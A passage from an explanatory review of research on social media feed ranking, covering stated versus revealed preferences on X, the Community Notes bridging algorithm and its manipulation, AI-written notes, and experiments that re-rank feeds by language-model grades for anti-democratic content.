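Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline. If someone wants 8 of 20 tweets, is indifferent to 7 and doesn't want 5, the new timeline contains all 8 and a random 2 of the 7.

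Tweets in this timeline were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and fewer were hostile to either political side. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

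A Democrat would therefore see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats and about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. That is probably more pleasant to read, but it doesn't obviously help a reader understand the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the new timeline and the engagement ranking.

The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform has many more, possibly including polite tweets from opponents that readers would accept. In a variant, the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets without political hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. In the example above, this rule would affect only the last two places, because the 8 wanted tweets would stay even if they were hostile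 to opponents.

### Likes, replies and personal values

Revealed preferences sometimes conflict with one another. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgements identified which of these values were expressed in the posts in their feeds.

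The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between each person's values and those expressed in the posts. A negative correlation means the two orders tend to run in opposite directions. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, and −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
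|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts agreed fairly well with what people said they valued. Replies didn't, but Twitter's 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the system learns from those replies to show them more such posts.

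The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence on replies. The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, and 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test whether the loop causes the mismatch. A repeat of the study again found the ranking more at odds with Democrats' values than with Republicans', though this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04. If a reply now counts for only as much as 10 likes, the loop may be weaker than it was.

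### Switching the feed on and off

A feed can also change what people want. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

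Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions to the right. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, than those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

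Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and 11.7% of users who switched to it followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following these accounts after leaving the ranked feed, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from them.

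The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook tested only the switch away from the ranked feed, and found no significant effect on attitudes. That switch had no significant effect on X either, but the opposite switch did. So a null result from turning a ranked feed off can't establish that the feed never influenced anyone.

The estimated effect of switching on the ranked feed comes from 1,206 people who had been using the non-default feed, and they may differ from people who join X and accept the ranked one. The estimates are also imprecise. The 5.5-point difference on the Trump investigations has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Some participants did not keep to their assigned feed, which probably makes the measured effects smaller than the true ones. Like the other studies of X described here, this one ended before X released its 2026 system.

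The experiment makes it harder to treat either revealed or stated preferences as fixed. If someone follows a political activist because the ranked feed recommended one, their later clicks on the activist's posts count as revealed preferences, and they may sincerely say they want such posts. Both the clicks and the stated preference partly reflect the earlier ranking.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

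Jon Kleinberg, who devised the hub and authority scores for web pages, worked with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan on a model that gives one explanation of why people would spend more time on posts they say they want less. The model treats a person as two selves. A reflective self, called *system 2*, decides whether to open the feed and bears the consequences. An impulsive self, called *system 1*, decides after each post whether to keep scrolling.

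Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes the number of steps in this model as following a geometric distribution, which means that the chance of stopping is the same after every step. Call that chance α and the expected number of posts L. The person reads one post, and with probability 1 − α is then back in the same position, so

L = 1 + (1 − α) · L, which gives L = 1/α

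Suppose each post is worth v to the reflective self and takes time that would otherwise be worth c. The net benefit of a visit is then (v − c)/α. A platform starts with feed A and considers two changes.

| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping after each post, α | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected posts per visit, 1/α | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of each post, v | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
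| Cost of the time for each post, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit per visit | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Feed B has more provocative posts than Feed A. These posts are worth less to the reader but make the feed harder to leave, so time spent doubles while the benefit halves. Feed C keeps the quality of A and is better at finding the next post the reader would enjoy, so both time and benefit double. The platform can't tell B from C by measuring time, because a visit lasts 20 posts in either case.

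Checking whether people come back wouldn't distinguish B from C either. The reflective self opens the feed as long as a visit is worth more than nothing, and a visit to feed B is still worth 1 point. If the value of a post fell to 0.9, each visit would leave the reader 2 points worse off, and a rational reader would stop coming. A drop in visits can therefore identify a harmful feed, but only after the feed's benefit is gone.

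The results on political tweets fit the two-selves model, but they also fit another explanation. Someone who replies to a false claim to correct it may have thought carefully about replying and be glad they did, yet still not want to see more false claims. In that case, the ranking is wrong to treat the reply as a request for similar posts, and more self-control by the user wouldn't help. X could lower the weight on replies under either explanation, but only the two-selves model gives it a reason to make the feed easier to leave.

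### What it costs to steer a feed

People who understand how the ranking works can try to train it. Shirali analyses this as a game in which readers first choose a pattern of engagement and the algorithm then shows them whatever keeps them engaged longest.

Suppose a person watches tempting videos for 20 minutes and useful ones for 5, but gets more out of the useful ones. If they open a tempting video with probability f and always open a useful one, recommending the tempting video yields an average of 20f minutes, and recommending the useful one yields 5. The algorithm recommends the useful video only if 20f is less than 5, so the person has to refuse tempting videos more than three-quarters of the time. In Shirali's notation, the condition is f < α(a)/α(b), where a is the tempting item and b the useful one.

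Someone who refuses a tempting video gives up something of value to them. In a simplified example, suppose they must turn down five videos, each worth 1 point to them, before the system starts offering videos worth 1.5. They give up 5 points and then gain an extra 0.5 with each new video, so they need ten new videos to break even. Someone who thinks fewer than 15 videos ahead does better to take what the feed offers.

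Shirali proves that such a threshold, the *critical horizon*, exists in a more general version of the game. People who plan further ahead than this can align the algorithm with their interests. Everyone else ends up serving the algorithm's objective of longer engagement. The horizon can be long, and it depends on other people's preferences. If many of them really prefer the tempting videos, the algorithm initially treats a new person as preferring them too.

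A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click that brings no reward, shortens the horizon substantially because it lets the reflective self express a strong dislike without giving up so many videos. X's "not interested" button comes close to this, and Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it meant people could improve their feeds with a bit of effort. But they need to know the button exists, and many YouTube users didn't know about a similar control.

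Shirali's proof applies to idealized people. In the model, each person's reflective self is perfectly rational, and the algorithm's estimate of everyone's strategy is correct. Real people would probably find it harder to steer the algorithm, since few of them know how skipping a post affects what they are shown.

Some people also use engagement to steer other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, for this reason. The researchers also used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added a neglected book to their shelves. Recommendations for people with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

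The campaign helped because the system had too little data on minority tastes to learn them. But participants recorded an interest in books they might not want to read, so their behaviour no longer showed what they preferred. In the theoretical part of the paper, such protests also benefit a platform that profits from engagement, because people interact more.

### Whether stated preferences are more reliable

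Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, partly because people's answers may not predict what they do and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone may say they want long reports on foreign policy because they would like to be the sort of person who reads them. People may also be unable to judge a subject they have never read about.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the company NewsGuard rated unreliable. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, the researchers had participants choose a fictional person and put together a news feed for that person. Participants considered these feeds more satisfying than one built to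 maximize engagement, and the feeds were also of higher quality. Participants prioritized accuracy and diversity but made room for posts that were entertaining or relevant to the fictional person.

This shows that people can turn their stated values into a usable feed and make the compromises that requires. It doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who had none. Choosing for someone else also avoids one bias but introduces another, since people may give a fictional person the news they think others ought to read. Nobody used the curated feed for a month, so we don't know whether even the people who made it would have kept reading it.

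The way the survey asked its questions may also have affected the answers. Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, in a question that named the author's account. Someone could answer no to a reasonable tweet because they disliked the author, which may help explain why the third timeline had fewer tweets from political opponents. The survey also asked about anger and hostility in the same tweets, which could have made people less willing to say they wanted more like them.

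General values are an even less direct guide to which posts a person wants to see. A person who ranks caring above security, as in the study by Epstein and colleagues, may still want to read about a war. A feed that matched their values perfectly could leave out news they need.

Participants in the audit answered the same questions about both timelines, so a general tendency to sound high-minded would affect both sets of answers and largely cancel out. It would cancel out less if people were especially reluctant to admit wanting angry political tweets, because the ranked timeline had more of them. The finding about what users prefer is therefore less certain than the finding that the ranking selected angrier tweets.

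Platforms can check survey answers and engagement data against each other. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make people more likely to stay. That would be hard to explain if the answers reflected only users' aspirations. But a score that combines surveys and engagement needs a relative weight for each, and platforms can't find the right weights from the data unless someone decides what the feed is for.

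Engagement and stated preferences also both leave out everyone except the reader. People may click on attacks on their opponents and honestly say they want more of them, so even a formula that combined both measures perfectly could fill a feed with insults. By contrast, X shows Community Notes, which are corrections that users write for posts, only when people who usually disagree with each other approve them.

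## How Community Notes measures helpfulness by agreement between opponents

A Community Note can correct a post or add context to it, and it usually links to a source. Volunteers called contributors write the notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the designers wanted notes that improve people's understanding and that people of different political views find helpful.

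People tend to like notes that correct their opponents, so if 90% of raters lean left, a plain vote mostly measures what the left thinks. The first version of Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A group that supplied 84% of the ratings could therefore get a note recommended on its own. Twitter replaced the vote with *bridging*, which favors notes that people who usually disagree with each other both rate as helpful. Researchers have since tried bridging on whole feeds.

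### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The method is a form of *matrix factorization*, which recommender systems use to predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
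- iᵤ, the user intercept, is how much more lenient this rater is than the average rater.
- iₙ, the note intercept, is how much approval the note gets beyond what the other terms explain.
- fᵤ, the user factor, is the rater's viewpoint, expressed as a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- fₙ, the note factor, is the note's position on the same line.

The product fᵤ · fₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The program finds the line that best explains who agrees with whom, without being given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In practice, this line is close to the political one.

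X treats the note intercept as the note's helpfulness. The program finds all these numbers by minimizing the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors, so the program attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose μ is 0.2 and 50 raters of average leniency, all at position −1, call a note helpful, and nobody from the other side rates it. To reach 1, the value of a helpful rating, the intercept and the factor must together supply the other 0.8. The split with the lowest penalty gives about 0.67 to the factor and 0.13 to the intercept.

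### Two notes and two groups

Suppose 90 raters are at −1 and 10 are at +1, based on how they rated earlier notes. Everyone in the first group likes note A and nobody in the second does, while 80% of each group likes note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 90 raters at −1 | 100% | 80% |
| Approval among the 10 raters at +1 | 0% | 80% |
| Approval among all 100 | 90% | 80% |
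| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.60 |

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the raters' positions are fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings. The slope is the note factor, and the height of the line at zero is μ plus the note intercept. When the groups are equally far from zero and the penalty is ignored, that height is the average of the groups' approval rates, regardless of their sizes. It is 0.5 for note A and 0.8 for note B, and subtracting μ gives the intercepts in the table.

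The 84% rule would have recommended A but not B. X's threshold for the intercept is 0.40, so B appears and A doesn't. Pennycook and Rand also gave two political sides equal weight when they tested ratings of news outlets, but they had to ask people which party they supported.

Weighting the groups equally gives a small group a lot of power. If five of the ten raters at +1 stop finding note B helpful, approval in their group falls to 30% and the intercept falls to 0.35. The note disappears, although 75% of all raters still find it helpful.

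### The current rule

The 0.40 threshold dates from the 2022 paper. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, confirm that X still uses it, with a single factor for each rater and note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published code also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X also requires at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero.

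The program also drops some raters. In the 2022 version, it scored all notes once, removed raters whose ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and scored the notes again. This filters out careless and malicious raters, but it can also remove someone who was right when most people were wrong.

### Notes that X doesn't show

X shows few of the notes that people write. Selvam and colleagues report that contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Of these, 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings or clearer agreement. Wojcik and colleagues say they wanted a strict rule because they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones, which would damage the project's reputation.

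X shows notes on divisive subjects least often. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings, using data from June 2026. X had shown 27.2% of the notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The notes on politics may have been worse, so these figures don't measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden. Truong and colleagues cite a study which found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

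They also ran X's code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the program withheld 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% under every condition tested. The simulated raters are simpler than real people, but the comparison suggests that missing ratings are a major reason helpful notes are withheld.

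People also disagree about things other than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two factors instead of one. The second factor improved predictions of held-back ratings by about a quarter as much as the first, and a third factor added almost nothing. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine were the most extreme on it, though they had no direct measure of anyone's trust. They also looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left and right. X showed 71.5% of the notes in this group that divided people least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

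Suppose 90% of people who trust health agencies like a note about vaccines, and 20% of people who distrust those agencies do. If both attitudes are equally common on the left and the right, 55% of each political side likes the note. With μ at 0.2, its intercept is 0.35, the same as for a mediocre note that 55% of everybody likes. Adding a second factor would distinguish the two notes, but the intercept would stay at 0.35, so X would also have to change its rule for showing notes. Requiring agreement across both divisions would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement across either one would show more.

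The designers said in 2022 that they expected to add factors as the number of contributors grew. Selvam and colleagues now object that extra factors might capture differences in writing style or humour, so the program would reward agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't.

A true note also fails if both sides dislike it. For example, a correction to a story that everyone enjoys gets an intercept of 0.10 if 30% of each group approves of the correction. The formula has no term for accuracy, so a false note that both sides like would pass.

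Some posts never get a note. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, point out that bridging can't correct for subjects and languages that no volunteers cover. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script. X showed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared notes with similar numbers of ratings. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore help more than lowering the threshold.

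### Accuracy, belief and resharing

Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID and vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team.

In December 2021, Twitter surveyed 7,387 users to test whether notes change what people believe. It showed some of them misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with notes. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

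Twitter had used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the winning algorithm's result was probably partly luck, as in regressional Goodhart. In a second survey, of 15,935 users with new notes, the reduction was 26%. The notes had no significant effect on whether users called the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a fact is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

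In a randomized test on the live site, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and in the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

Notes often arrive too late to prevent most of a post's spread. A study of notes up to January 2025, cited by Truong and colleagues, found an average delay of 26 hours. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%.

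### Coordinated rating

Bridging makes it harder for one side to promote its own notes, but people can coordinate to fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues estimated from past data that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

That estimate covers the core formula without X's other protections. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to the research, it also began to calculate a separate score from ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays hidden. A note that passes these checks attracts more ratings once it is public and may lose its status.

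Hiding a good note may be easier, because opponents only need to withhold their approval. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes they targeted. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an apparent real case, in which the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note on one of his posts as not helpful. The note had reached helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another.

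### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which both people and language models write notes but only people rate them, in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. By June 2026 X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes with helpful status. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes with helpful status rose by 86% in the year after AI writers started. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

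In an independent test, raters generally scored AI notes higher than human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage shrank towards the extremes, especially on the right. In their main model, it was about 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 on the political scale and 0.01 for one at +0.5.

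X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, and the penalty in the formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters also tagged the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, but the study measured raters' approval, not the notes' accuracy.

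The Community Writer also optimizes for approval. It drafts several notes, picks the best with a model trained on past ratings, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Miller and colleagues defend the limit as a way to save raters' time, but it also gives AI writers a reason to correct scams and avoid elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, from Agents of Influence, found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a correction.

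### Meta's adoption of the method

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which use X's open-source algorithm. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months, or 6% of those proposed, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. In the EU, where fact-checkers still worked, Meta labelled about 35 million Facebook posts over the same period. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one fact-check can lead to labels on many posts.

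A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, as the old fact-checks did. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, doubted that such a slow system with so few notes could do much about harmful misinformation, and advised against introducing it in some countries.

The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the amateurs behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. The bridging formula does not specifically reward checking facts, since a note that adds useful background can win approval from both sides without addressing whether the post is true.

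## How feed experiments score posts for social values

Community Notes can't score a note until enough people have rated it, and most notes never get enough ratings. A language model can grade every post in a feed before anyone reads it. Researchers have used such models to rank feeds by values that engagement metrics don't measure, such as respect for elections or goodwill between political opponents.

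### From survey questions to grades for posts

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, turn a construct that social scientists already measure with surveys into written rules for grading posts. They test the rules with human graders, then give the same rules to a language model. They call the result a *societal objective function*.

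One feed experiment scored posts for anti-democratic attitudes, which an earlier study of 32,059 people had measured with eight variables. One of these variables is support for undemocratic practices, and its survey items include the statement that a party should not accept the results of elections it loses.

Jia and colleagues graded posts by how much they would promote each of eight attitudes in readers, because a post has no beliefs of its own for a survey to measure. The graders couldn't observe readers, so they looked for features of the text. For animosity towards the other party, the two features were partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The eight grades add up to a score between 8 and 24, and the feed puts posts with low scores first.

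A grading rule can differ a lot from the survey item it is based on. The rule for undemocratic practices gives a post 3 if it supports such a practice, calls opponents names and is emotional or exaggerated. It gives 2 to a post that supports no such practice but has either of the other two features. An insult can therefore raise a post's score for undemocratic practices even if the post doesn't mention any. A calm argument that governors should ignore court rulings fits none of the grades, so the grader has to choose one without guidance from the rule.

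Two of the researchers graded 405 political posts from Facebook and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 then graded 200 of the posts, which the team had not used to refine the model's instructions. Its total scores differed from the human scores by 1.2 points on average, with an alpha of 0.78. Agreement on individual variables was much more uneven.

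| Variable | Alpha, GPT-4 and human grades | Identical grades |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 90.0% |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 0.69 | 89.0% |
| Avoiding contact with the other party's supporters | 0.69 | 77.5% |
| Distrust of people in general | 0.61 | 79.0% |
| Biased judgement of political facts | 0.51 | 56.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 97.5% |
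| Support for undemocratic practices | about 0 | 72.5% |

The human graders gave 99% of the posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, so a program that always gave a 1 would have matched them 99% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 72.5% of the time, so it graded more than a quarter of the posts higher. It may have applied the rule about exaggeration more literally. Jia and colleagues point out that these errors hardly affected the overall order, because the human grades on this variable were nearly all the same. But that also means open support for undemocratic acts had little influence on the ranking, which mostly reflected animosity, distrust and the other more common variables.

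### Seven versions of a political feed

Jia and colleagues tested the human grades on an imitation social media site. They randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of seven groups. Six groups saw 60 political posts each, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a *feeling thermometer*, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares each group with the one whose feed was ranked by engagement.

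| Version | Difference in warmth, degrees |
|---|---|
| Posts with high anti-democratic scores moved down | +5.0 |
| Such posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | +4.5 |
| Such posts hidden behind a content warning | +3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal attention to both political sides | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | +4.8 |
| No feed | +8.1 |

Sorting by date worked about as well as sorting by the new score, and participants who saw no feed were the warmest on average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against engagement ranking than for the societal objective function. Support for undemocratic practices did not differ significantly between the groups.

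In a second experiment with 558 people, GPT-4's grades worked as well as the human ones. Average warmth towards the other party was about 25 degrees with engagement ranking and 31 with GPT-4's ranking. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, so the average person in the GPT-4 group felt warmer than about 60% of the engagement group.

These are large effects for a few minutes of reading, but every post was political. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that only 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts are political. Participants also rated the other party right after reading, while the posts were fresh in their minds.

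### Ten days of re-ranking X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) applied the same eight variables to people's own feeds on X. In the summer of 2024, its 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, used a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and could reorder it before they saw it. A language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four, and about a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds did.

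The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). These effects are similar in size, although the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the second only 23% more. The intervals are too wide to establish much about how warmth depends on the number of hostile posts, but there is no sign that the two change in proportion.

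Surveys inside the feed also measured mood. When people saw fewer hostile posts, their anger fell by 5 points and their sadness by 4 on a 100-point scale, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. The researchers detected no difference in emotions after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1 degrees to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. This helps convey the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that a week of re-ranking undoes three years of change, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended and nobody measured how warm they felt a month later.

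The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and think any effect would be small, but their figures don't rule out a larger one. People reshared 0.46% of posts when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. When their feeds had more hostile posts, they reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the control group for that test. The samples were too small to distinguish these differences from chance, but a platform would notice if reshares really fell by more than a third.

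### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers at once on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. More than 17,000 people installed a browser extension, and the study covers the 9,386 who answered a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the rankers or to the platforms' default order. Three of the rankers had won a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two, which were based on Google's Perspective classifiers.

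- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by six qualities that classifiers look for in the text: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six scores but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that GPT-4o judged surprising, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
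- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 outlets that two rating companies consider reliable, up to 15% of a user's daily posts. It matched the stories to topics the user had already seen.

The second ranker gives each of the six good qualities a weight of 1/6, moral outrage a weight of −1/18, and insult and toxicity a weight of −1/8 each. Suppose a patient's angry account of a hospital's mistake averages 0.50 on the six qualities and scores 0.9 for outrage. It gets 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, ahead of a bland, polite post that scores 0.40. If the patient also insults the surgeon and the post scores 0.9 for insult and 0.8 for toxicity, it loses another 0.21 and falls behind. A post can therefore express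 some anger and still rank well, but insults carry a heavy penalty, whether or not the surgeon deserved them.

The researchers registered ten primary outcomes before the rankers started. They later merged two of them (meaningful connections and experiences on the platforms) because both used questions from the same survey. Polarization, positive experiences and active time changed significantly. In the table, † marks results significant at the 5% level.

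| Ranker | Polarization, SD | Positive experiences, SD | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
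| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The effect on polarization is tiny. A difference of 0.027 standard deviations would make the average person with a new ranker less polarized than about 51% of the control group. All five estimates point in the same direction, which makes a real effect more plausible. But the pooled result has a p-value of about 0.02, and a strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require 0.005 or lower.

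The polarization index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer part measures how much warmer people feel towards their own party than the other. That gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, which on its own was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees from the experiment on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. In the new study, about half of the change in the index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. If the thermometer ratings split the same way, people warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees.

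The increase in time on X is surprising, since platforms are supposed to have already tuned their feeds to hold attention. Participants averaged three minutes a day on X in the browser, so an extra 0.32 minutes would be an increase of about a tenth. However, the paper's figures for all five rankers are almost identical to its figures for the two Perspective rankers combined, on every platform, so one set may be mislabelled. A plain average of the five separate estimates is +0.13 minutes for X, −0.29 for Facebook and −0.12 for Reddit. Four of the five rankers still increased time on X, though two of those increases weren't significant.

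Add News reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened people's reported experiences the most. The experience survey asked, for example, whether people had seen anything that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. An accurate report about a war could lead someone to say yes to both, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse feed.

The other six primary outcomes did not change significantly: support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, well-being, knowledge of the news and negative emotions. Add News had no significant effect on knowledge of the news, although its designers expected an increase. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

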